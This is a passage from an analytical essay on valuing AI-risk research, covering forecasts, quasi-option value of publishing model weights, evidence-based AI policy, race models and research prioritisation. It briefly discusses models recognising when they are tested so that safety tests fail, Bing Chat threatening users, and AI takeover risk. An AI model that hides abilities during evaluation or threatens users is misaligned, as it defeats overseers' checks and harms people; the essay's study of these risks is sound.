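A "no" may be harder to interpret than the participants assumed. Seven years without evaluators finding the abilities would reassure Yael because she would expect them to notice the abilities if they existed. Since the participants made their forecasts, METR has run short of tasks long enough to measure the best models, and other researchers have found that models often recognise when they are being tested. If evaluators can no longer tell whether a model has an ability, their failure to find it should reassure her much less.

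Nobody knows yet whether people will change their minds as they predicted. McCaslin and colleagues note that there is little evidence on how accurate conditional forecasts are, and that their forecasters often struggled at first to make theirs consistent. They suggest asking the same people again once the answers for 2030 are known. If someone's estimate has moved much more or much less than they predicted, their belief scores were a poor guide to what the evidence was worth to them.

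## Whether to research, act or wait

In a personal post written while recruiting for AI Impacts, Grace (2022) guessed that one more person with general skills would do more good by improving everyone's understanding of AI risk than by joining the best available effort to reduce it. A funder might instead conclude that it is time to stop studying AI risk and act on it if most people expect the evidence of the next few years to change their views only a little.

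### Grace's case for understanding first

By "understanding the situation" Grace means finding out what will happen with AI and how different interventions would change it. Her examples include how fast an intelligence explosion would go and whether systems without goals of their own would be safe. "Intervening" covers technical safety research and work on policy. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

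1. Advanced AI plausibly poses a substantial risk to human survival. If it doesn't, showing this would free many capable people to work on something else.
2. The people working on the risk understand it poorly. They disagree about the basic scenario, and their explanations of how extinction would come about vary from person to person and from year to year.
3. Better answers would change what they should do.
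4. Few people look for those answers. Grace guesses that between ten and a hundred times as much labour goes into intervening.
5. A year of one person's research has a reasonable chance of redirecting far more than a year of other people's work.
6. An extra generalist should therefore try to understand the situation.

She supports the claim that answers would change plans by describing what people should do on different timelines. If advanced AI is five years away, they should build relationships with the likely developers and try to align systems similar to current ones. If it is 20 years away, slower basic research and movement building look better. If it is 100 years away, they should work on nearer technologies and on society's general ability to respond to such risks.

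Grace doesn't think people who intervene will pick up this understanding along the way. Someone who tries to get AI laboratories to collaborate will learn how laboratories make decisions, but not whether collaboration would make the future safer. She allows for exceptions, since some technical work also reveals a lot about how AI systems behave.

Her argument depends mostly on how many people intervene for each one who studies the situation, and on the chance that research will redirect their work. If the ratio is 100 to one, the average researcher has to make everyone else's work only 1% better to be worth as much as another intervener. At ten to one, the figure is 10%. For a single project, if a year of research has a 1% chance of moving 1,000 person-years into work that does 20% more good, it is worth 1% × 1,000 × 20%, or two person-years. If it could redirect only 100 person-years, it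 would be worth a fifth of a person-year, and the researcher would have done more good by spending the year intervening.

### The premises in 2026

The largest questions remain poorly understood. The philosopher Toby Ord gives an 80% chance that transformative AI will arrive between three and 100 years from now. Bengio and colleagues report a lack of evidence on how to measure the severity, prevalence and timing of emerging risks, and on how well the remedies work outside the laboratory. Narrower questions have had much more attention. When Grace wrote, METR had not published its time horizons and nobody had run a trial like Hong's, so a newcomer to those questions can now expect to add less.

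Many answers that would change plans are easy to name but hard to get. Ord expects the uncertainty about timelines to last until the events happen. The forecasters in the previous section expected to learn little from any single question about the years before 2030. A researcher therefore has to consider both how much a year's work would change the current best answer and how much effort the answer would redirect.

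Grace admitted that she had not measured the ratio of labour carefully. Both sides have grown since 2022. Over 100 experts helped to produce the 2026 survey, and 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models, which created work for the people carrying out those plans. We can't work out the ratio from these figures. A lopsided ratio also isn't necessarily a mistake, because a city needs more firefighters than fire investigators. Grace's better evidence is her list of about a hundred projects that her organisation, with two full-time staff, had no time to do.

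Now that the field is larger, research can redirect more money and labour, but only if people change their minds. In the 2023 study, eight weeks of debate barely changed either group's views. I think the argument for research still supports particular studies that a named decision-maker has asked for, but its general conclusion is less secure than it was in 2022.

### Actions that look good under every answer

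The case for acting without more research is that some actions make sense whatever the research would find. For example, improving security for model weights and training officials to understand AI are useful whether timelines are short or long. If the findings wouldn't change what a funder does, it should act without paying for the research.

That conclusion requires an action that is best under every answer, not just good under every answer. Suppose the foundation in the two-programme example finds a programme F worth 7 units whether AI comes soon or late. At a 50% credence in "soon", F beats both A at 6 and B at 5.5, so the foundation should fund F if it has to choose today. Perfect information is still worth 2 units, because A would yield 10 if AI comes soon and B would yield 8 if it comes late. The 75% study is worth 0.5 units, down from 1.375 without F. A dependable option makes research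 less valuable, but research is worthless only if one option is best in both columns, as programme D was.

Grace replies by comparing AI risk to a danger down a dark corridor. Even if someone proved to her that the right plan was the same for a dragon and for a cliff, she would still pay a lot for a light, because it would let her strike or jump at the right moment. In VOI terms, the light informs many small choices that the table leaves out. This seems right, but a funder can't use it to work out how much to pay.

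Many of these actions can also go ahead alongside research because they don't compete with it. For example, a law that makes developers report serious incidents takes almost nothing from a foundation's research budget.

### Keeping a choice open

Besides acting or studying, a decision-maker can postpone the choice and see what turns up. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry in the same year, worked out the value of waiting when one of the options is irreversible. In their standard example, the owner of a forest can clear it for farming now or later but can't bring it back, and may learn in the meantime that the forest is more valuable than anyone thought. The value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment is called quasi-option value.

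Publishing a model's weights is a commitment of this kind. For the laboratory that put a 20% chance on its model being dangerous, suppose publication is worth 10 units if the model is safe and −30 if it is dangerous, plus *d* units if it happens this year, because people get to use the model sooner. Suppose also that the laboratory will know for certain in a year whether the model is dangerous.

| Plan | Expected value |
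|---|---|
| Publish now | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 + d = 2 + d |
| Never publish | 0 |
| Wait a year, then publish only if the model is safe | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |

Waiting is better if a year's delay loses less than 6 units of value. If the laboratory would learn nothing during the year, waiting would be worth 2 units and the delay would be a pure loss.

Real tests are less informative. The next table uses the safety test from the earlier example, which can't distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one if the model recognises the test.

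| What the laboratory will have after a year | Largest delay cost worth bearing |
|---|---|
| Certain knowledge | 6 |
| The test, if the model surely can't recognise it | 4.6 |
| The test, with a 50% chance that the model can recognise it | 2.2 |
| The test, if the model surely can recognise it | 0 |

Quasi-option value can be understood as the value of information to a decision-maker who hasn't yet committed. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, credits this interpretation to Michael Hanemann. If V is the value of publishing next year, quasi-option value equals E[max(V, 0)] − max(E[V], 0), which is 8 − 2 = 6 for the laboratory. Fisher showed that the formula economists use for the value of postponing a business investment, such as a factory, has the same form. An option to postpone has value only because its owner will learn more while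 still free to choose. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* also subtracts the loss from delay, which gives 6 − *d* here. Both versions lead to the same decision.

This result depends on the decision being irreversible. If the laboratory offered the model through its own servers, it could launch now, collect the *d* units, and withdraw the model next year if it proved dangerous. If *d* already accounts for any harm in the first year, launching now would be worth 8 + *d*, and waiting would never be better. All-or-nothing choices are also a special case. Hanemann found in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) that some of the results change when people can commit by degrees, as a laboratory does when it gives a few outside testers access first.

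Economists have few measurements of how large quasi-option value is in practice. According to the OECD, a study of Costa Rican forests found that quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than the problem of valuing what the forests do for the rest of the world. A survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa found that the chance to learn for another year accounted for more than 75% of the average amount they would pay. Neither result is a sound basis for estimating quasi-option value for AI.

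### When waiting is also irreversible

The owner of the forest loses only a year of farming by waiting, but someone who waits to deal with a danger may lose much more. The OECD makes this point about climate change, where money spent on prevention can't be recovered if it proves unnecessary, but spending it too late allows warming that can't be undone.

Suppose a government puts a 20% chance on a kind of AI system being dangerous. It can adopt a rule that costs 10 units and would prevent a loss of 100. Acting now costs 10, and never acting costs 20 on average. If the government waits a year it will learn the truth, and it will need the rule only if the danger is real. But a real danger has a chance *r* of doing its damage during that year. Waiting then has an average cost of

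0.2 × (100r + 10 × (1 − r)) = 2 + 18r

Waiting is cheaper than acting now if *r* is below about 44%. If the possible loss is 1,000 units, with the price of the rule and the probability of danger unchanged, the cost of waiting becomes 2 + 198*r* and the break-even point falls to about 4%. When the loss could be catastrophic, even a small chance that it will arrive before the evidence is enough to justify acting first.

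This calculation underlies the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe. Their survey makes no policy recommendations, so it doesn't cover how governments should resolve the dilemma. It does show how quickly the evidence changes. The survey came out in February 2026 and covers work published before December 2025.

One practice they describe, the "if-then" commitment, avoids part of the dilemma. A developer decides in advance what it will do if a test gives a certain result. For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices create and use biological weapons, the developer will strengthen its security, restrict access and monitor use in real time. The developer doesn't have to act before the evidence arrives, and it can't easily explain away a positive result afterwards. If it keeps its word, the test is certain to bear on a decision.

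But the commitment depends on the quality of the test, and a model that detects the test may never trigger the commitment. Bengio and colleagues also note that these plans usually lack explicit numerical limits on risk, and that outsiders have done little to check whether companies follow them. One study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept some and neglected others.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

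The dilemma became a political argument in 2024, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill called SB 1047. He wrote that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had urged him to veto it, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of mass-casualty harm from advanced models. Martin Casado, an investor, wanted to keep the existing rules until people understood the marginal risk, meaning how much AI adds to the dangers of ordinary computer systems.

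Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers made a more careful proposal in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024). They asked for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal policy" and set four milestones: a classification of risks, research on the marginal risk of each, a classification of possible policies, and a blueprint that matches policies to circumstances.

In quasi-option terms, this is a case for waiting before an expensive commitment. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that waiting doesn't produce the evidence. They distinguish two kinds of rule:

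- Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell.
- Process regulation limits how they go about it, as a nutrition label does.

Casper and his colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process regulation, because those rules generate the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including registering the most advanced systems with a government body, commissioning outside risk assessments, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. When they compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, the European Union had adopted most of these measures at least in part, and the United States had adopted very few. Laws passed since then include California's SB 53, which requires developers to be open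 about their safety plans and to report incidents. Bengio and colleagues think it is too early to tell what effect such laws have.

We can use the last example to estimate the value of a reporting requirement. There, the government assumed that it would learn the truth within a year. Suppose instead that it has a chance *k* of doing so, and that it adopts the 10-unit rule at the end of the year if it still doesn't know. With a possible loss of 100 units and *r* at 10%, waiting costs 3.8 + 8 × (1 − k). If *k* is 20%, waiting costs 10.2, so the government should act now at a cost of 10. If compulsory reporting raises *k* to 80%, waiting costs only 5.4. The reporting requirement is therefore worth 4.6 units (10 − 5.4) to the government, and those who want to wait for evidence have the most reason to support it.

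Casper and colleagues also argue that the existing evidence is biased, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers study what is easy to measure. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what had gone wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. An unprecedented disaster also leaves no record until it happens. The tobacco and fossil-fuel industries spent decades asking for more proof of harm.

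They also point out that the article did not disclose that five of the 17 people behind the 2024 proposal had ties to AI companies. Readers should know about those ties, but they don't make the proposal wrong. Its central claim about highly committal policy is compatible with most of the 15 measures. The two groups disagree more about who should have to produce evidence than about what evidence is for.

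Developers could object that the paperwork is a burden and makes stricter rules more likely. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest companies have already promised to do much of it, and that if legislators later pass stricter rules because of the documents, the evidence will have served its purpose. They don't consider how rival developers would react to the same documents.

### When information makes a race more dangerous

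Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. As the EA Forum's *AI race* explains, the model fits any technology where the first team to succeed takes most of the benefit and can get there sooner by relaxing its precautions. The steps are these:

1. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows it down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins.
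2. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.
3. A team gets 1 unit if it wins safely and nothing if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, it gets 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing to that rival.
4. The teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets out these three cases.
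5. Each team chooses the level of safety that is best for it, given what the others do.

Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 0.5, and both know that the leader is ahead by 0.1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the follower can win by choosing just under 0.3. Winning is then worth almost 0.3 to the follower and losing is worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, so it would cut its precautions and overtake. The leader can foresee this and has to cut its own precautions first, to 0.2. At that level, the follower would have to go below 0.1 to win and does just as well by losing. The winner's safety level therefore equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. In this example it is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

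If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, neither knows whether it is ahead. If each capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.4, both teams choose a safety level of 0.4, because with a further cut a team would lose as much in the cases it would have won anyway as it would gain by winning more often.

| | Neither team knows the capabilities | Both teams know both capabilities |
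|---|---|---|
| Average safety of the winner | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Chance of disaster | 60% | 73% |
| Average payoff to each team | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Information makes disaster more likely and leaves both teams worse off on average. *Racing to the precipice* presents this as surprising, and also finds that more teams and greater enmity between them can increase the danger. With four teams and the other figures unchanged, the winner's average safety is 0.2 when no team has information and 0.16 when every team has full information.

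This is consistent with Good's theorem that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a choice. If one team secretly learned both teams' capabilities while its rival knew nothing and stayed at 0.4, the informed team's average payoff would rise from 0.30 to 0.41. But the theorem assumes that gathering evidence doesn't change the situation, and here it does, because the rival also learns the capabilities and then behaves differently. Each team would most like to have the information alone, but would rather neither team had it than both.

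The model covers only one kind of information. The teams already know exactly how dangerous each shortcut is, so the model leaves out the possibility that solid evidence that a method was unsafe might scare real developers into taking more care. The race also lasts only one round. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the effect described in its title, which gives some experimental support to the idea that relative position matters.

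*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder to hold a public debate about the risks, and that officials who fear falling behind might accept a double-digit chance of losing control. People can't object to that risk if they don't know about it. The measures that Casper's group proposes would partly address this by giving governments the full documents and everyone else a redacted version.

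A funder should therefore ask who else will read a study and what they will do with it. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed could help a government decide how soon it needs rules. The estimate could also persuade a rival laboratory that it is behind.

### When labour is most useful

Even a study that is worth doing may be worth more in another year. Ord discussed this in 2014 in an essay for the Global Priorities Project. One consideration favours delay, which he calls nearsightedness. People see distant dangers dimly, so early work may address the wrong risk, or the right risk in the wrong way. Four considerations favour an early start:

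- Course setting: a change of direction does more good the sooner it happens.
- Self-improvement: a skill or a better-run organisation pays off for longer.
- Growth: an hour spent recruiting early on might produce a hundred hours of work later.
- Serial depth: some research has to happen in stages, and extra people can't do the last stage before the first.

Ord guessed that specific research in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that growth or course setting could be worth ten times as much as ordinary work. He advised the field to spend the next decade mostly on direction, skills and growth, and to turn to specific risks in later decades. A reader commented that a movement needs real research to gather around, and that trying things teaches lessons that planning doesn't. Ord had already allowed for some early research for those reasons.

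That decade has passed, and the expected date has hardly moved. Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert expected roughly human-level AI by 2040, and his own median for transformative AI is now 2038. Most of the waiting time is gone, so nearsightedness is a much weaker reason to put off specific work. Grace's case for understanding is largely a case for course setting, which also loses value as less time remains.

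In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues against planning for a single date when transformative AI will arrive. He says governments should hedge against early arrival, when society would be least prepared, because waiting for the uncertainty to resolve would leave time for only the crudest responses. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more. He gives a one in five chance that transformative AI will come within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect would keep about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that when someone's best project needs five to ten years, it will still be their best about half the time after they take timelines into account.

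The same discount applies to research. By Ord's figures, a five-year study keeps 80% of its value if its results are still current when it ends. Results from a test of today's models are less likely to stay current than those from a history of past technologies.

The choice of which timeline to plan for depends on how much good people can do in each, as well as on its probability. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) makes this comparison for AI research becoming fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Two Forethought researchers estimated how good the future would be in each case if humanity avoided a takeover by AI. Both rated 2035 highest, one by 29% and the other by 54% over 2027. They thought a very early date would make it easier for a few people to seize power, and a late one would give authoritarian governments more influence. Preventing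 a takeover is worth more when the future it protects is better, so by these estimates someone should concentrate on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk by 29% to 54% more in that case than in the 2035 one.

Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start at once probably meet that condition, and that funders probably don't, because they can't usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. The likelihood of each date still matters. Suppose a researcher could reduce the risk by twice as much if the date is 2027 rather than 2035. Her work would then do about 1.6 or 1.3 times as much good with the 2027 date, depending on the set of estimates. If she thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, she should prepare for 2035. The researchers who made the estimates warn that they might have ranked the dates differently on another day.

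### Leaving questions to AI researchers

Waiting might also make research cheaper. Forethought expects that funders could one day hire as many equally skilled AI workers as a project needs, without a search. A funder might therefore leave today's questions for those workers.

Suppose an answer would improve decisions by *v* units a year for the next five years. People can find it now at a cost of 10 units, or AI systems can find it in three years at a cost of 1. Research now is worth 5v − 10, and research later is worth 2v − 1, because it misses the first three years. The two plans are equally good when *v* is 3. If *v* is higher, the foundation should start now, even though the later research costs a tenth as much.

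The calculation assumes that AI systems will be able to do the work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner published encouraging results in August 2026 in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI systems devise training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery, without much loss of general ability. The best methods substantially reduced the misbehaviour, and also worked on a test that the systems hadn't trained against, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Giving the systems ideas from human researchers to start from did not improve the results.

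This success may not carry over to work that is harder to score. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, so their systems could try a method, see the score and try again. Models have done worse at more open-ended work, such as the new AI evaluations that METR's staff judged useless. Most of the questions on Grace's list, such as how an intelligence explosion would unfold, have no benchmark, and people find it hard to judge even human-written answers.

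A funder can therefore most safely put off work that has a reliable way to score its results and whose results can wait a few years. The scoring method itself should be built early, because it determines how much the AI systems will be able to do. There may also be little time to use them. Forethought expects little opportunity to employ AI researchers under human control if full automation comes by 2027, and more if progress is slower. People have to decide whether to trust the systems' conclusions about alignment before handing over the rest of the research.

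## Why returns from different research areas are hard to compare

To rank research areas by VOI, a funder needs five things for each one: the decision it could affect, the chance that it produces a result, the chance that the result changes the decision, the average gain if it does, and the cost. The last four combine into a single figure:

Value per dollar = P(result) × P(change | result) × average gain from a change / cost

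The 75% timelines study fits this template. It is certain to produce a result, and at a 50% credence in "soon" there is a 50% chance that the result makes the foundation switch from programme A to programme B. Switching gains 2.75 units on average, including the cases where it is a mistake. The study is therefore worth 1 × 0.5 × 2.75 = 1.375 units, before dividing by its cost.

### One data project and one conceptual project

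Suppose a funder is comparing two real proposals. One would repeat Hong's trial of novices in a biology laboratory, using current models. The other would pay a few researchers to work out what passing a safety test proves about a model that may have recognised the test. The ranges below are invented, but much narrower ones would be hard to defend.

| | Repeat of the biology trial | Analysis of what a passed test proves |
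|---|---|---|
| Decision affected | How strictly a laboratory limits biological questions | Whether a laboratory relies on behavioural tests to release a model |
| Chance of a clear result | 50% to 80% | 5% to 30% |
| Chance that the result changes the decision | 5% to 20% | 2% to 20% |
| Average gain if it does | 10 to 100 units | 50 to 5,000 units |
| Cost | $2 million to $3 million | $0.5 million to $1 million |
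| Value per million dollars | 0.08 to 8 units | 0.05 to 600 units |

Per dollar, the conceptual project could be anywhere from 1/160 as good as the trial to 7,200 times as good. Reaching either extreme would require every entry to be at its limit, so the likely range is narrower. If each row is a 90% interval, the errors are independent, and the estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the ratio has a median of 6.7 and a 90% interval from about 0.3 to 145.

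More than half of that spread comes from one entry, the gain from the conceptual project. If its upper limit were 500 units instead of 5,000, the middle value of the ratio would fall from 6.7 to about 2.1. A funder with only an afternoon to improve this comparison would do best to work on that entry.

Disputed probabilities would make the ranges wide even for a single project. Comparing areas adds several other problems.

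### Studies can be worth more or less together

Suppose a foundation can make one of two grants. Grant G funds the drafting of laws that will help only if advanced AI and a government ready to regulate it arrive together, whether both come soon or both come late. Grant H funds the drafting of temporary rules for the years when one has arrived without the other. Each grant is worth 10 units if the timing it is designed for occurs and nothing otherwise. AI and such a government are each equally likely to arrive soon or late, independently of each other.

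Without research, either grant has a 50% chance of success and an expected value of 5 units. If the foundation learns when AI will come but not when the government will be ready, the chance of success is still 50%, so the knowledge is worth nothing. The same is true if it learns only when the government will be ready. If it learns both, it can always choose the right grant and get 10 units, so the two studies together are worth 5 units. Scoring each study separately would put both at the bottom of a ranking.

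Overlapping studies, by contrast, are worth less together than the sum of their separate values. A second, independent timelines study as accurate as the first would raise the total only from 1.375 units to about 1.47, because the foundation would change its mind in most of the same cases. A funder using a ranking that valued each study at 1.375 units might buy both, although the second adds less than 0.1.

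Ten projects have 1,023 possible combinations, too many to value separately. A funder can group projects by the decision they inform and, within each group, value the pairs likely to affect each other's value. It should also recalculate after each result, since a study that was worth nothing on its own may be worth 5 units once someone answers the companion question.

### The area that looks best

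If a funder picks the research area with the highest estimated return, the actual return tends to be lower than the estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed this in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It happens because areas whose returns are overestimated are more likely to be picked.

Suppose a funder picks whichever of three research areas has the highest estimated value, and each estimate has a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 unit. If the areas are equally good, the highest estimate is 0.85 units too high on average. If their true values are 1 unit apart, the average overestimate falls to 0.54 units and the funder picks the best area 73% of the time. If they are 2 units apart, the overestimate is 0.21 units and the funder picks the best area 92% of the time. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction of a mistake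 in their simulation. They had originally put the overestimate for a gap of 1 unit at 0.22, less than half the corrected figure.

If all the estimates are equally noisy, the funder will be disappointed but should still choose the highest. If some are noisier than others, the highest may be the wrong choice. A summary posted under the forum post *The best cause will disappoint you* describes a simulation in which speculative and well-studied options were equally good on average, but the errors for the speculative ones were four times as large. The highest estimate belonged to a speculative option 93% of the time, and choosing that option was usually a mistake. Ignoring the speculative options saved nearly twice as many lives on average as choosing the highest estimate.

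Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what is typical for projects of its kind:

Adjusted value = typical value + α × (estimate − typical value), where α = 1 / (1 + (σᵥ / σₘ)²)

Here σᵥ is the standard deviation of the estimate's error and σₘ is the standard deviation of the true values. Suppose projects are typically worth 2 units and σₘ is 2.

| | Data project | Conceptual project |
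|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 6 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of the error | 1 | 4 |
| α | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Adjusted value | 5.2 | 3.6 |

The adjustment puts the data project ahead. But someone who thinks most conceptual projects achieve little and a few redirect a whole field will expect the true values of conceptual projects to vary much more. With a standard deviation of 6 for these projects, α rises to 0.69 and the adjusted value to 7.5, so the conceptual project is ahead again. One reader of the forum post similarly argued that causes differ so much in impact that the curse matters less than other errors.

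Nobody has measured how much the true values of AI-risk projects vary. Records for charities are far better, yet GiveWell says in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that it does not know whether its own adjustments are correct, because it rarely observes the true values. The right adjustment also depends on its purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing the best treatment after an experiment, distinguishes picking the best option from accurately estimating how good the chosen option is. A foundation that has set aside money for AI-risk research mainly needs to pick the best project, while a government deciding whether to spend on such research or on roads also needs an accurate estimate of the chosen project's value.

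### Problems of unknown difficulty

The "chance of a result" in the template depends on how hard the problem is, and for much of AI risk nobody knows this even to within a factor of ten. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* gives building an economical fusion reactor and writing down a concrete description of human values as examples of such problems. A programme to give every child a laptop would also be hard, but people could estimate its cost fairly well.

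The post proposes a simple model for such cases. A problem has some threshold of resources, and people solve it when total spending reaches that threshold. Since nobody knows the threshold, the model treats each doubling of spending within a plausible range as equally likely to reach it. If the range runs from *x* to *y*, then:

Chance of success by the time spending reaches z = ln(z / x) / ln(y / x)

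Suppose a problem could plausibly cost anywhere from $1 million to $1 billion to solve. Before any work begins, each doubling of spending within that range has about a 10% chance of being the one that solves it. If people have spent $10 million without success, the next $10 million has about a 15% chance. If they have spent $100 million without success, the next $10 million has only about a 4% chance. The model therefore favours solvable problems on which people have spent little.

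It also makes some ignorance less costly. If the upper limit were $10 billion instead of $1 billion, the 15% chance would fall only to 10%. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute when he worked on this question, turned the model into an estimate of value:

Benefit per dollar = p × B / (R × ln(y / z))

*B* is the benefit of having a solution for a year, *R* is current yearly spending, *z* is total spending so far, and *p* is the chance of success before total spending reaches *y*. For fusion, he guessed a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, spending of $5 billion a year and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reached 100 times the amount spent so far. The formula gives about $22 of benefit per dollar. He offered this as a reason to calculate more carefully, not as a finished answer.

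The logarithm does not help if the problem may be impossible. A funder who cannot say whether the chance that a satisfactory definition of "aligned" exists is 5% or 50% still has a tenfold uncertainty in *p*. The formula also assumes that someone will eventually solve the problem anyway, so extra money brings the benefits forward. Cotton-Barratt notes that a one-off use, such as breaking a cypher to read a single message, needs a different calculation. The same is true of some AI-risk research. For example, a method for detecting hidden aims might do much more good if it arrives before the first very dangerous release than if it arrives a month after.

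Cotton-Barratt argues that returns are also roughly logarithmic for whole fields with many different problems. If so, exponential growth in spending should produce results at a steady rate. Approvals of new drugs in the United States have followed this pattern, although other explanations are possible. He also cites evidence that results grow faster in young fields, as the square root of the number of contributors.

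Other work has nearly constant returns. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of paying people to haul away trash, where twice the money removes about twice as much. Running an established safety test on each new model is more like hauling trash than solving fusion. The better area to fund can therefore depend on the amount of money, so a funder should compare areas at the amount it plans to spend.

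### Outputs without a common unit

Years of healthy life are a rough common measure for medical research. In Cotton-Barratt's example, medical spending rises by 3% a year while healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, so each 3% increase in total resources goes with about 0.6 months of extra healthy life. A funder can use that record to estimate what the next increase will achieve.

Research on AI risk produces test scores, arguments, lists of scenarios and trained people, and nobody has a common measure of their value. Barrett's measure, risk reduction per dollar, would work in principle, but nobody can estimate it for an essay. *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, a Future of Life Institute interview with Cotton-Barratt about a model by his colleague Max Dalton, reports that technical research is easier to model than strategic research because its feedback is clearer. Funders who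 compare only what they can model may therefore neglect strategic work for reasons unrelated to its value.

A changed decision can serve as the common unit, but several projects often contribute to the same change. Suppose one project produces a worrying test result and another produces an argument for why the result matters. Together they lead a laboratory to cancel a harmful release, a gain of 10 units, but neither would have been enough alone. If we credit each project with what would have been lost without it, each gets 10 units, for a total of 20. If either project would have been enough alone, the same rule gives neither any credit.

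Suppose an argument and a test can lead a laboratory to a decision worth 10 units. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing credit, gives each project 5 units whether the laboratory needs both or either would be enough. It averages what a project adds over every order in which the projects could have arrived. This is a fair way to divide credit for a past decision, but it can mislead a funder choosing the next grant. If the argument is certain to appear anyway, funding the test adds 10 units when the laboratory needs both and nothing when either is enough. The funder should estimate what will happen without its grant and check what other funders are planning, so that two funders do not each spend 8 units on a result worth 10.

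### Findings that nobody uses

An accurate and timely study can still go unread, or reach only readers who have no power over the decision. Suppose a laboratory has a 50% chance of acting on a capability test that its own staff run, and a 5% chance of acting on an outside essay. To match the test's expected value, the essay would have to be ten times as valuable if the laboratory acted on it.

These chances differ between areas for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the research. A laboratory with an if-then commitment already has a procedure for using a test result, but few organisations have one for using a new argument. Funders can improve the odds by asking the intended reader, before the work begins, which findings would change the plan and by what date. If the reader cannot name any, the funder has learned something about the second probability in the template with almost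 no effort. Promises to use research may also be too optimistic, so it helps to check how often the same reader has acted on earlier studies.

### A survey of research priorities

In *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues made the most direct attempt to rank the field. They divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written important papers in those areas, to rate them. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 replied, each rating the areas they knew.

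The respondents rated their agreement with two statements on a five-point scale. The importance statement was that solving an area's main problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25.

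| Research area | Importance (number of ratings) | Tractability (number of ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| How new abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
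| Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |

Six of the survey's top ten research areas involve better tests of dangerous capabilities, while the theory of machine learning scored poorly. Access control had one of the highest scores for importance, but respondents doubted that $10 million would achieve much. It might rank far higher with a budget of $100 million.

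Small changes in the ratings or the scale could alter the exact order. If one of the three people who rated the importance of the top area had given it a 3 instead of a 5, that area would have fallen to sixth place. "Mechanistic understanding and limits of LLM reasoning" scored 17.5 and "Evaluation methodology and metrics" scored 17.4, but numbering the same answers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5 would reverse their order.

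Multiplying the two scores also doesn't produce a VOI. The importance score is for a complete solution that people put to use, while the tractability score is for making some progress with $10 million. Neither score covers who would use the findings. The scale also has no way to record possible harm, although one respondent worried that research on emerging abilities could help developers make more capable systems.

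Of the 53 people surveyed, 52 found at least one area both important and tractable. O'Brien's group treat this as a strong signal for funders, but it is weaker than that because people rated areas in which they had expertise. The survey was also anonymous, so nobody can check whether they favoured their own work. The group advise readers to treat the results as one piece of evidence among many.

### A ranking of risks

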